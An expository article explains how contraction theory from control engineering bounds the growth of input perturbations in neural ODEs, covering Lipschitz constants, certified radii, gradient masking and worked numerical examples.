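# Contraction theory and the robustness of neural networks to input perturbations

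## Neural networks as dynamical systems and the problem of perturbed inputs

Contraction theory is the study of dynamical systems whose trajectories draw together over time. A dynamical system consists of a state, which is a list of numbers, and a rule for how that state changes. A trajectory is the path the state follows from one starting point. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) calls a system contracting if the distance between any two trajectories shrinks at least as fast as exp(−ct) for some positive rate c. Control engineers use this property to show that a machine will settle into the same behaviour however it starts.

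A change to an image too slight for a person to notice can lead a neural network to assign the wrong label. To counter this, *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs* (Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate, 2022) proposes a network that computes by running a contracting system, so that the change shrinks as the network computes its answer.

### Residual layers as steps of a differential equation

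An image classifier passes a vector of numbers through a series of layers and reads a label off the result. In a residual network, or ResNet, each layer keeps the vector it receives and adds a correction to it:

x_{k+1} = x_k + f(x_k, θ_k)

Here θ_k stands for the weights of layer k, the numbers that training adjusts.

The same formula appears in numerical analysis. A differential equation dx/dt = f(x, t) gives the velocity of the state x at each time t. The forward Euler method solves it approximately by treating the velocity as constant for a short time h and moving the state to x + h f(x, t). For example, the equation dx/dt = −x, starting from x = 1, has an exact solution of about 0.368 at time 1. Ten Euler steps of length 0.1 each multiply the state by 0.9 and end at 0.349, while one step of length 1 gives 0. An ordinary residual layer is an Euler step with h = 1, as Kuehn and Wöhrer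 (2026) explain in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, so depth in the network corresponds to time in the equation.

Murari and Sherry, in *Dynamical systems-based neural networks with increased robustness*, credit the mathematician Weinan E with introducing this view in 2017. A year later, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, considered the limit of more layers and smaller steps, where a single velocity function replaces the separate layers. They trained this function and used a standard numerical solver to compute the output, with the solver adjusting its steps to reach a requested accuracy. They replaced the six residual blocks of a small ResNet with one such equation and tested both networks on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The new network had an error rate of 0.42% with 0.22 million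 weights, compared with 0.41% and 0.60 million for the ResNet.

According to *A Unified Representation of Neural Networks Architectures* (2025), a deep enough ResNet can match the output of a given neural ODE (a network of the kind Chen and colleagues built) as closely as one likes on a bounded set of inputs. But a given ResNet need not be close to any natural differential equation. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022) give a counterexample in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*. Let the state be a single number that starts at 0, let each of N layers add θ²/N to it, and let the weight θ alternate between 1 and −1. Every layer adds 1/N, so the network ends at 1. If a differential equation interpolates linearly between the same weights, θ passes through zero between each weight and the next. The average velocity is then only 1/3, so the state ends at 1/3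 no matter how large N is.

Trajectories of a neural ODE also cannot cross, because two trajectories that reached the same state at the same time would be identical from then on. But Sander and colleagues trained a 300-layer ResNet whose trajectories do cross. For a ResNet to correspond to a neural ODE, its weights must change gradually from one layer to the next. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) relies on a similar assumption for transformers, the architecture behind language models. Its proof that the layers approach a single differential equation requires the weights to converge to a fixed function of depth.

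A theorem about differential equations does not carry over to an off-the-shelf ResNet without further argument. Applying the theorem is easier to justify when the designer starts from the equation and discretises it with small steps, which is the approach in most work on contracting networks.

### Where the input enters

A neural ODE usually has a layer or two before the dynamics and another after them. Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025), in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

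- encoder: x(0) = φ(z)
- dynamics: dx/dt = f(x, t), from time 0 to time T
- readout: y = ψ(x(T))

The encoder φ turns the image z into a starting state x(0), and the readout ψ turns the final state into one score per class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. The image enters the model only through x(0), so a small change to the image can affect the scores only by changing x(0).

Kuehn and Wöhrer trained a system on 4,000 points in the plane, arranged in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. No straight line separates the crescents at time 0. In the trained system, trajectories near the origin spiral outward and bring points of the same class together, while farther out the flow pushes the two classes in opposite directions. By the final time, a linear readout can separate the classes.

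Other networks that run a dynamical system receive their input through the update. A recurrent network processes a sequence, taking in a new input u_k at each step through the update x_{k+1} = F(x_k, u_k). An equilibrium network uses the same input u in every update until the state stops changing and satisfies x* = F(x*, u). The output depends on this fixed point, which *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) treats as a function x*(u) of the input. In both designs, the starting state is chosen for convenience, often as a vector of zeros, and carries no information about the input.

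### Noise and attacks

Random noise from a camera sensor or a bad transmission line does not depend on the network that receives it, whereas an adversarial perturbation is a change that someone computes to make a particular network fail.

Two norms are standard for measuring the size of a perturbation. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. On an MNIST image with 784 pixels, a change of 0.1 to every pixel has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 2.8. The choice of norm therefore affects which perturbations a guarantee covers. A guarantee for all perturbations with an ℓ2 norm up to 1 covers equal changes to every pixel only up to about 0.036 per pixel.

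An attack can change a network's output far more than random noise of the same size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why using a linear score, a weighted sum of n pixel values whose weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who may change each value by ε increases those with positive weights and decreases those with negative weights. Every change then raises the score, for a total of εmn. If the signs of the changes are random instead, their effects mostly cancel, and with weights of equal magnitude the score typically moves by about εm√n. The attack's effect is therefore larger by a factor of about √n, which is 28 for an MNIST digit and nearly 400 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

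The gap also appears in real networks, which are nonlinear. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026) cites experiments on neural operators, networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations. Deliberately chosen changes to fewer than 1% of the input values raised the relative error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%, and these attacks succeeded more than 98% of the time. Random changes of the same magnitude almost never succeeded. A network that tolerates random noise may therefore have no resistance to deliberate attacks.

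Two attacks recur throughout the literature, and both use the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. One, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST digits, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, FGSM caused one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks to misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

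Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind, moving the image back into the allowed ε-ball whenever a step takes it outside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

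### Lipschitz constant and margin

An attack can show that a network is fragile. To show that it is robust takes a bound on every possible perturbation, and the usual tool is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can multiply the distance between two inputs. For the function 3x the constant is 3. For a curve it is the steepest slope: the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in neural networks, is steepest at 0 and has the constant 1/4. (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove this value and point out that earlier work had used 1.)

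The Lipschitz constant of a composition of functions is at most the product of their Lipschitz constants. For a neural ODE, this bound is the product of the constants for the encoder, the dynamics and the readout. It can be very loose, since each stage may stretch different inputs the most. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) reports a bound for an ordinarily trained network that is about 40 times larger than the steepest slope found by searching.

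Sensitivity is only half of the matter, because a score can move without changing the label. The margin is the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of the runner-up. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the map from input to scores, no perturbation of ℓ2 size below

margin / (√2 L)

can change the prediction. This size is a certified radius. The √2 covers the worst case, in which the leading score falls while the runner-up rises by the same amount.

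Suppose a classifier takes a single number x and gives class A a score of 2x and class B a score of −2x, so it answers A for positive x and B for negative x. Changing x by d changes the two scores by 2d in opposite directions, so the pair of scores moves a distance of 2√2·d and L is 2√2. At x = 0.5 the scores are 1 and −1, the margin is 2, and the certified radius is 0.5, exactly the distance to the boundary at 0. If the score of B is instead fixed at 0, the boundary stays where it was, but L drops to 2 and the margin to 1. The formula then certifies a radius of only 0.35, which is still valid but smaller than the true distance of 0.5.

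Robustness depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant L. Halving every score in the example halves both, which leaves the classifier exactly as vulnerable to perturbations as before. A small Lipschitz constant is therefore little evidence of robustness unless the margin is also reported.

### Gradient masking

Many papers offer no certificate and instead report a network's accuracy under FGSM or PGD attacks. This figure can overstate robustness but not understate it, because a better attack might succeed where these failed. The overstatement is large under gradient masking, when the gradients mislead the attack but damaging perturbations still exist. For example, if a network's score changes in steps, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow, but a tiny perturbation across the edge of a step can still change the label.

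Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways a defence can mask its gradients. The gradients may be missing or numerically wrong, the defence may add randomness, or a long chain of computation may make the gradients vanish or explode. They examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven depended on masked gradients. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They also listed three warning signs: a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, an attacker without access to the gradients does better than one with access, or an attack with no limit on perturbation size fails to reach 100% success. The last is suspicious because an attacker who may replace the whole image should always succeed.

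*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still lists gradient masking among the most common reasons a defence looks effective but later breaks. Neural ODEs deserve particular care because they are long chains of computation by design. In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) suspected masking in solvers with adaptive step sizes.

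### Starting points and inputs

The design of a neural ODE does not guarantee that a small perturbation stays small. Kuehn and Wöhrer describe how training makes neighbouring points near the boundary between two classes move in opposite directions, so a small gap at time 0 can become large by time T. A contracting system would shrink the gap instead. Zakwan and colleagues (2022) base their argument on the fact that in a neural ODE "the input data corresponds to the initial condition", so reducing the effect of the initial condition over time also reduces the effect of the perturbation.

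That step depends on where the input enters. If the input is the starting state of dx/dt = −x, a change of 0.1 in the input leaves a difference of 0.005 after three units of time. If the system instead starts from zero and the input acts throughout, as in dx/dt = −x + u, it contracts at the same rate, but a change of 0.1 in u leaves a difference of 0.095 after the same time. *Learning Stable Controlled Dynamical Systems via Input-Contraction Neural Differential Models* (2026) treats the two cases separately for this reason. It proves that trajectories converge when they share the same input signal. When the signals differ, it uses a separate bound, with an extra assumption about how strongly the velocity responds to the input.

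Even the neural ODE poses a difficulty, because its starting state holds all the network's information about the image, including what distinguishes a 3 from an 8. If a system's state stops depending on where it started, is the system also insensitive to small changes in its input, and can it be so without losing the large differences that the label depends on?

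## What contraction is and why trajectories converge

Written as an inequality, contraction with rate c > 0 means that any two trajectories x(t) and y(t) of the same equation dx/dt = f(x, t) satisfy

|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ exp(−ct) |x(0) − y(0)|

at all later times t. The same bound must hold whichever moment counts as time 0, and it has no constant in front of the exponential, so a gap cannot widen even briefly. Aminzare and Sontag (2014), in *Contraction methods for nonlinear systems*, call this convergence "with no overshoot".

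Checking the definition directly would require solving the equation from every pair of starting points. Contraction theory instead uses a condition on the velocity function f that can be checked at each state separately.

### From the Jacobian to exponential decay

Start with two trajectories that are very close together, and write δ for the gap between them. If one trajectory is at x, the other is at x + δ and has velocity f(x + δ, t). To first order this is f(x, t) + Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f with respect to the state. Subtracting one velocity from the other leaves

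dδ/dt = Jδ

The squared length of the gap is δᵀδ, and the product rule gives its rate of change:

d/dt |δ|² = 2δᵀJδ = δᵀ(J + Jᵀ)δ

The second equality holds because δᵀJδ is a single number and so equals its own transpose, δᵀJᵀδ. So only the symmetric matrix J + Jᵀ affects the length of the gap. The antisymmetric part of J just rotates the gap.

Now suppose that J + Jᵀ ⪯ −2cI at every state and every time. This notation means that δᵀ(J + Jᵀ)δ is at most −2c|δ|² for every vector δ, or equivalently that no eigenvalue of J + Jᵀ exceeds −2c. Then

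d/dt |δ|² ≤ −2c|δ|²

A quantity decays at least exponentially if its rate of decrease is always at least a fixed multiple of its size. The squared length is therefore at most exp(−2ct) times its initial value, and taking square roots shows that the length is at most exp(−ct) times its initial value.

For the one-dimensional equation dx/dt = −x − x³, the Jacobian is −1 − 3x². It never exceeds −1, so the system contracts with rate 1, and trajectories far from the origin converge much faster than that. For a pure rotation in the plane, J + Jᵀ is zero, so the distance between any two trajectories stays constant.

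### Pairs that start far apart

A geometric argument covers trajectories that are far apart, where the first-order approximation fails. If every point on the straight line between the two starting points follows the system, then at any later time these points form a curve that joins the two trajectories. Each short piece of the curve is a gap between close neighbours, so it shrinks at least as fast as exp(−ct), and so does the length of the whole curve. The curve's initial length is the distance between the starting points, and the distance between its ends never exceeds its length. The distance between the trajectories at time t is therefore at most exp(−ct) times their initial distance.

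Aminzare and Sontag give an algebraic version. The difference f(y, t) − f(x, t) equals A(y − x) exactly, where A is the average of the Jacobian along the segment from x to y. If every Jacobian on the segment satisfies the condition, so does their average. The calculation for δ then applies to y − x, with A in place of J.

Both arguments use states that neither trajectory may ever visit, so the theorem assumes a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Without convexity, trajectories can move apart even where the Jacobian is negative, as in dx/dt = x − x³. Its Jacobian is 1 − 3x², which is at most −0.92 wherever x is at least 0.8 or at most −0.8, and no trajectory leaves that set. But trajectories from 0.9 and −0.9 approach resting points at 1 and −1, so the distance between them grows from 1.8 toward 2. The set consists of two pieces, and the Jacobian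 becomes positive in the gap between them. Checking the condition only at states that training data reach could miss such a gap.

### A condition without derivatives

Many networks use the ReLU activation, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The corner at zero means that the Jacobian does not exist everywhere. A condition on f itself avoids the problem:

(x − y)ᵀ(f(x, t) − f(y, t)) ≤ −c|x − y|² for all x, y and t

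The left side is half the rate of change of |x − y|², so the distance between any two trajectories decays exponentially, whether they are close together or far apart. This inequality is the one-sided Lipschitz condition. When f is differentiable on a convex region, it is equivalent to the condition on J + Jᵀ. Letting y approach x gives the Jacobian condition, and averaging the Jacobian along the segment between x and y recovers the one-sided condition. Aminzare and Sontag also prove the converse of the main result, that a system that contracts with rate c in a given norm must satisfy the one-sided condition in that norm. Every system that meets the definition therefore passes the test.

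An ordinary Lipschitz constant would be a poor substitute for the one-sided constant because it ignores whether trajectories move together or apart. The systems x' = −100x and x' = 100x both have a Lipschitz constant of 100, which implies only that gaps between trajectories grow by at most a factor of exp(100t). In the first system, gaps shrink by a factor of exp(−100t). The one-sided constants distinguish the two systems because they are −100 for the first and 100 for the second.

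### Discrete steps

A computer runs the system in steps, x_{k+1} = F(x_k). The system is contracting if F has a Lipschitz constant ρ below 1. Each step then multiplies the distance between any two trajectories by at most ρ, so k steps multiply it by at most ρᵏ.

Discretising a contracting equation does not always produce a contracting map. An Euler step has F(x) = x + h f(x). If f satisfies the one-sided condition with rate c and has an ordinary Lipschitz constant L, expanding the square gives

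|F(x) − F(y)|² ≤ (1 − 2hc + h²L²) |x − y|²

The term −2hc comes from contraction, and the term h²L² is the error from moving in a straight line for the whole step. The factor is below 1 when h is smaller than 2c/L². For dx/dt = −3x, both c and L equal 3, so h must be below 2/3. An ordinary residual layer takes a step of length 1, which for this equation multiplies the state by −2 and doubles every gap, even though the equation itself contracts quickly.

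If the velocity of a contracting system has a finite Lipschitz constant L, its Euler iteration is also contracting for any small enough step size. *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (Davydov and Bullo, 2024) states that a time-invariant system with a Lipschitz velocity is contracting if and only if its Euler iteration is contracting for some positive step size.

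### Why there is one equilibrium

A system is time-invariant if f depends on the state but not on time. If such a system contracts on the whole space, it has exactly one equilibrium, a state where the velocity is zero.

To see why, compare a trajectory x(t) with the same trajectory run slightly ahead, x(t + h). Because f does not depend on time, both solve the same equation, and the gap between them shrinks at least as fast as exp(−ct). Dividing the gap by h and letting h go to zero turns it into the speed of the trajectory, so

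|f(x(t))| ≤ exp(−ct) |f(x(0))|

Integrating this speed over all future time gives a path length of at most |f(x(0))|/c. Because this length is finite, the trajectory converges to a point where the speed is zero, which is an equilibrium. No second equilibrium can exist, because the distance between two equilibria would stay constant, and contraction requires it to shrink.

The argument also bounds the distance from the starting point to the equilibrium. For dx/dt = −2x + 6, a trajectory from 0 has initial speed 6 and contraction rate 2, so the equilibrium is at most 6/2 = 3 away. It is at x = 3. Engineers usually prove stability by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases along every trajectory until the system reaches equilibrium. As Aminzare and Sontag point out, constructing one generally requires knowing the equilibrium first. The contraction test doesn't require this, and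 any system that passes it automatically has two Lyapunov functions: the speed |f(x)| and the distance to the equilibrium.

If f changes with time, trajectories still converge to each other but may not converge to a fixed point. *Convergent systems vs. incremental stability* (Rüffer, van de Wouw and Mueller, 2013) gives the example dx/dt = t − x. Its Jacobian is −1, so it contracts with rate 1. Every trajectory approaches the line x = t − 1, which grows without bound. If f is periodic in time, a contracting system has a unique periodic trajectory that attracts all the others.

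A neural ODE whose weights vary with time need not have an equilibrium. If the weights are fixed and the ODE contracts on the whole space, it has a single equilibrium, and every image would converge to that equilibrium if the ODE ran forever.

### A stable system that amplifies perturbations

Engineers often judge a linear system dx/dt = Ax by the eigenvalues of A. If all of them have negative real parts, every trajectory eventually decays to zero. This test is weaker than contraction, as a system with two coordinates shows:

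dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂

The linear system x′ = Ax with A = [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] has both eigenvalues equal to −1. Because the system is linear, the gap between two trajectories obeys the same equations. If the gap starts at (0, 1), its second coordinate decays as exp(−t) but feeds into the first, which becomes 10t exp(−t). At t = 1 the gap is (3.68, 0.37), about 3.7 times its initial length, and it shrinks back to that length at about t = 3.6. A network that ran this system and stopped at T = 1 would therefore pass an enlarged perturbation to its readout.

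The matrix A violates the Jacobian condition because A + Aᵀ is [[−2, 10], [10, −2]], which has eigenvalues 8 and −12. The positive eigenvalue means that a gap in the direction (1, 1) initially grows at rate 4.

Control engineering also has systems in which one decaying quantity drives another. A controller often has to act on an estimate of a machine's state, and errors in the estimate disturb the machine while they fade. The error bound in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* contains the same factor t exp(−ct) when the estimate and the machine converge at the same rate. The combined system is exponentially stable but not necessarily contracting.

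### Measuring distance differently

The growth in the example depends on how one measures the gap. Multiply the second coordinate by 10, so that the new coordinates are y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = 10x₂. The equations become

dy₁/dt = −y₁ + y₂

dy₂/dt = −y₂

The new matrix plus its transpose is [[−2, 1], [1, −2]], with eigenvalues −1 and −3. Setting −2c equal to the larger eigenvalue, −1, gives a contraction rate of c = 0.5 in these coordinates. The gap (0, 1) now has an initial length of 10, and its transfer into the first coordinate no longer makes the measured length grow.

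Nothing about the system has changed, so the guarantee has to weaken when one translates it back. A gap in the new coordinates is never shorter than in the old ones and never more than 10 times as long. In ordinary distance, then,

|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ 10 exp(−0.5t) |x(0) − y(0)|

At t = 1 this bound allows growth by a factor of 6.1, and it does not fall below 1 until t = 4.6. A weight of w on the second coordinate gives a rate of 1 − 5/w and a constant of w, so increasing the weight increases both. With w = 100, the rate is 0.95 and the constant is 100. The resulting bound is looser than the one for w = 10 at t = 1 (39 against 6.1) but tighter at t = 10 (0.0075 against 0.067).

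The general form of this device is a metric, which measures a gap by √(δᵀPδ) for some positive definite matrix P. In the example P is diagonal, with entries 1 and 100. The contraction condition becomes

PJ + JᵀP ⪯ −2cP

and the constant in ordinary distance is the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of P.

Aminzare and Sontag show that a linear system with a fixed matrix contracts in some metric of this kind exactly when all the matrix's eigenvalues have negative real parts. This equivalence can fail when the matrix changes over time. Suppose a system alternates between A and its transpose Aᵀ, following each for one unit of time. The eigenvalues are −1 at every moment, and each matrix contracts in its own metric, but no single metric works for both. Each two-unit cycle can multiply a perturbation by about 13.8. A neural ODE with time-varying weights could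 behave in the same way, so checking the eigenvalues of its Jacobian at each moment does not establish that perturbations fade.

### From Banach to Lohmiller and Slotine

The oldest part of the theory is a theorem that Stefan Banach published in 1922. If a map multiplies all distances by at most some ρ below 1, applying it repeatedly leads from any starting point to the same fixed point. The argument about the equilibrium applies the same idea in continuous time, with the flow of the differential equation in place of the map.

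D. C. Lewis applied the idea to differential equations in a 1949 paper. According to Jouffroy's *Some ancestors of contraction analysis*, the paper already contained most of the results of modern contraction analysis, including the exponential convergence of trajectories and the unique periodic solution. Two years later, Lewis published both upper and lower bounds on the distance between trajectories. A lower bound gives the minimum distance that must remain. In the weighted coordinates of the example, the eigenvalues −1 and −3 mean that the distance between any two trajectories shrinks at a rate between 0.5 and 1.5.

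Seifert in 1958 and Opial in 1960 found the same results again, apparently without knowing of Lewis's work. Jouffroy reports that Seifert later published a note acknowledging that Lewis had come first. In numerical analysis, Germund Dahlquist used related tools in a 1958 thesis to study the errors of methods for solving differential equations. Davydov and Bullo list eight versions of the one-sided Lipschitz condition that researchers introduced separately, under names such as "uniformly decreasing" and "QUAD" maps.

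Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine brought the subject to the attention of control engineers in 1998 and called it contraction analysis. They worked with the infinitesimal gap δ and let the metric M vary with the state and the time. The condition then gains a term for the rate at which M changes along a trajectory:

dM/dt + MJ + JᵀM ⪯ −2cM

The extra term is necessary because a change in the metric alone can make a gap appear to shrink. In the alternating system, the metric would have to jump at every switch, and these jumps would cancel the apparent shrinkage.

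A more recent line of work, much of it by Francesco Bullo's group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, keeps the measure of distance fixed but allows norms other than the Euclidean one. Its main tool is the logarithmic norm, which Dahlquist and Sergei Lozinskii introduced independently. For a matrix A it is

μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h falls to 0

where ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector in the chosen norm. Since I + hA is an Euler step of length h, μ(A) is the fastest rate at which any gap can start to grow. A system contracts with rate c when μ(J) ≤ −c at every state and time. For the Euclidean norm, μ(A) is half the largest eigenvalue of A + Aᵀ, which recovers the original condition. For the ℓ∞ norm, it requires only addition: take each diagonal entry, add the absolute values of the other entries in its row, and keep the largest total. The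 matrix of the two-coordinate example gives −1 + 10 = 9.

Whether a system contracts can depend on the norm. Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo (2021), in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks*, give the matrix [[−1, −1], [2, −1]], which contracts with rate 0.5 in the Euclidean norm. It does not contract in the ℓ∞ norm, which requires each row's diagonal entry plus the absolute value of its other entry to be negative. The second row gives −1 + 2 = 1, and no reweighting of the two coordinates makes both row sums negative. Conversely, Aminzare and Sontag analyse a model of one molecule binding to another that contracts in a weighted ℓ1 norm (the weighted sum of absolute differences) but not in the Euclidean or ℓ∞ norm, however the coordinates are weighted. For a neural network, proving contraction in one norm and measuring attacks in another introduces a conversion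 factor, as a change of metric does.

*Contraction Theory for Dynamical Systems* (Bullo, 2026, edition 1.3) covers both kinds of norm and applies them to systems including Hopfield networks, an early type of recurrent neural network.

### Contraction and asymptotic stability

An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it and converge to it. They can converge at any rate and can temporarily move away from the equilibrium. Contraction compares trajectories with each other rather than with an equilibrium.

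Asymptotically stable systems can therefore lose their stability when they are connected. Aminzare and Sontag consider the matrix [[1, 2], [−2, −3]], whose eigenvalues are both −1. The first coordinate would grow on its own, and the system is stable only because the second coordinate counteracts that growth. They then couple two copies of the system so that each coordinate moves toward its counterpart in the other copy, with strength 0.25 for the first coordinate and 3 for the second. The strong coupling of the second coordinate suppresses this counteracting effect, and the difference between the copies grows at a rate of about 0.06. This cannot happen to a system that contracts in a metric with a diagonal P, but no such metric exists for this matrix.

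In nonlinear systems the detours can be enormous. Rüffer and colleagues call a system convergent if it has a single bounded trajectory that attracts all the others. Any two trajectories of such a system must end up together, which makes it tempting to treat convergence and contraction as the same thing. They construct a convergent system in the plane whose trajectories spiral inward, and turn faster the farther out they are. With distance r and angle φ measured from the attracting trajectory, the equations outside the unit circle are

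dr/dt = −r

dφ/dt = r²

Two trajectories start in the same direction from the centre, at distances 100 and 100.05. The outer one turns slightly faster, and by t = 0.5 it is half a turn ahead, on the opposite side of the centre from the other. Both have moved inward to a distance of about 61, but the gap between them has grown from 0.05 to about 121, a factor of more than 2,000. Starting farther out makes this factor larger, without limit. Each trajectory's distance to the centre fell throughout, so a test that tracks only that distance would not detect the growing gap.

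Rüffer and colleagues prove that such unlimited separation is impossible if the system stays within a bounded region. There, convergence implies that the gap between two trajectories stays below a bound that depends on the initial gap and shrinks over time. But the bound may start at a very large multiple of the initial gap, and it need not decay exponentially.

In another example, dx/dt = −x for |x| below 1, and x moves toward the origin at a constant speed of 1 elsewhere. Trajectories from 10 and 10.1 both go directly toward the origin and converge to it, but they move at the same speed for the first nine units of time, so the gap between them stays at 0.1. A network that stopped at T = 5 would not benefit from the later convergence.

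Contraction is a much weaker property if any metric is allowed. As Davydov and Bullo note, any nonlinear system with an exponentially stable equilibrium is contracting in a suitable state-dependent metric, throughout the region from which trajectories reach that equilibrium. A proof of this kind may guarantee little about a network that stops at a fixed time T. If c is the contraction rate and K is the constant that converts the metric back into ordinary distance, the dynamics multiply a perturbation by at most K exp(−cT), which guarantees a reduction only if T exceeds ln(K)/c.

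## The case for contraction when the input is the starting state

In a neural ODE, an altered image starts a second trajectory of the same system, so the contraction theorem applies directly to the two trajectories. If the system contracts at rate c, the gap between their states shrinks to at most exp(−cT) of its initial size by time T, when the readout receives them. With c = 1 and T = 2, at most about 13.5% of the gap remains.

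Zakwan and colleagues made this argument in 2022 and developed it further in 2025. It holds for deliberate attacks as well as random noise, because the contraction bound applies to perturbations in every direction, including the worst one. The attacker also cannot use the image to disturb the state after time 0, because the image does not appear in the equation.

If a contracting network loses information about its starting state, it may also lose the information needed to identify the digit in the input image. Zakwan and colleagues (2025) respond that the network stops at a finite time T and that the designer can tune c. For example, suppose all distances shrink at exponential rates between 1 and 1.5. At T = 2, two images whose states start 10 apart are still between 0.50 and 1.35 apart, while a perturbation of 0.1 has shrunk to 0.0135 or less.

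Contraction also sets only a minimum rate at which differences shrink, so a system can shrink some much faster than others. In the system dx₁/dt = −x₁, dx₂/dt = −5x₂, a gap in x₁ shrinks to 13.5% after two units of time, and a gap in x₂ to less than 0.01%. If the label depends only on x₁, a perturbation that falls mostly on x₂ nearly disappears while the classes remain distinguishable. In the best case, training would find dynamics like these.

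### A bound for the whole network

The theorems in both papers cover the path from x(0) to x(T) and omit the encoder and the readout. A guarantee about images has to include them. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the three stages, with exp(−cT) for the dynamics, shows that a change δ to the image moves the scores by at most L|δ|, where

L = L_encoder × exp(−cT) × L_readout

If an encoder has a Lipschitz constant of 3, the readout has a constant of 5, and the dynamics have c = 1 and T = 2, the bound L is 3 × e⁻² × 5, or about 2.03. If the dynamics only preserved distances, the bound would be 15. The network can therefore enlarge a perturbation even though its dynamics contract. For L to be below 1, cT would have to exceed ln 15, which is about 2.7.

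De Marinis, Murari and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation properties of neural ODEs*, give the same bound for a linear encoder and readout and show how large the middle factor can be without contraction. They trained a neural ODE on MNIST with no constraint on its dynamics. Gaps between its trajectories could grow at an exponential rate of at most 4.65, or by a factor of at most about 105 over one unit of time, though real perturbations may grow less. A contracting system with c = 1 would guarantee a factor of at most 0.37 over the same time.

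When De Marinis and colleagues constrain the dynamics, they also fix the size of the encoder's and readout's weights. Otherwise those layers could offset the contraction by stretching distances more. In the example, a readout constant of 37 instead of 5 would bring L back to 15.

The same reasoning works for a stack of layers. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses it to test verifiers, which are programs that try to prove that no perturbation up to a given size changes a network's label. These tests need networks whose correct answer is already known. One of the paper's constructions passes the image through D convolutional blocks, each of which multiplies ℓ∞ distances by at most some λ below 1. Together they multiply a perturbation by at most λᴰ, so ten blocks with λ = 0.8 leave at most 11% of it. The designer then sets the margin above the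 largest possible change in the score, which guarantees that the network is robust. Tests on these and other constructed networks exposed bugs in existing verifiers.

### From the bound to a certified radius

The certified radius, margin / (√2 L), comes from this bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues derive the factor √2 as follows. Suppose a perturbation δ lowers the leading score by a and raises a rival's score by b. The vector of scores moves by at most L|δ|, so √(a² + b²) is at most L|δ|. The gap between the two scores shrinks by a + b. For a given a² + b², this sum is largest when a and b are equal, so it is at most √2 L|δ|. The label cannot change while this amount is smaller than the margin.

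With a margin of 1 and L = 2.03, the radius is about 0.35. A perturbation of size 0.3 moves the starting state by at most 0.9, the final state by at most 0.12 and the scores by at most 0.61. The margin then falls by at most 0.86, so the label does not change. For a perturbation of size 0.4, the bound allows the margin to fall by up to 1.15, so it no longer guarantees the label, though the label may well stay the same.

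Without contraction, the same network would have a certified radius of 0.047. If the margin stayed at 1, running the contracting dynamics until T = 3 would raise the radius from 0.35 to 0.95, and each additional unit of cT would multiply it by e, about 2.7.

Some versions of the formula are looser or tighter. Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, divide by 2L instead of √2 L, which gives 0.25 in the example. Their proof lets both scores change by the full L|δ| at once, which is impossible in the ℓ2 norm but possible in the ℓ∞ norm, where the factor of 2 is correct. For a linear readout, Tsuzuku and colleagues obtain a tighter result by comparing the weights of two classes directly. If the difference between the weight vectors of the two leading classes has length 5, then 5 replaces √2 × 5 in the formula, and the example's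 radius rises to 0.49 provided no other class gives a smaller radius.

Computing the radius for a new image takes one run of the network, because L is the same for every image and the run gives the margin. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, caution that a certified prediction is stable but may still be wrong. If the network in the example reads a 3 as an 8 with a margin of 1, the certificate guarantees that it also reads every image within 0.35 of that one as an 8.

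### Six points in the plane

In a 2022 paper, Zakwan and colleagues compared an ordinary neural ODE with a contracting one based on equations from Hamiltonian mechanics. They trained both on six points in the plane, three from each of two classes. Both networks used a linear readout and learned to classify all six points correctly.

The researchers then drew a disc around each training point and looked for the largest radius at which every point inside every disc still received the right label. This radius was 0.21 for the ordinary network and 0.7 for the contracting one. The ordinary network's flow stretched the discs around some points into long shapes that crossed the readout's boundary. In the contracting network, the images of the discs stayed on the correct side of the boundary.

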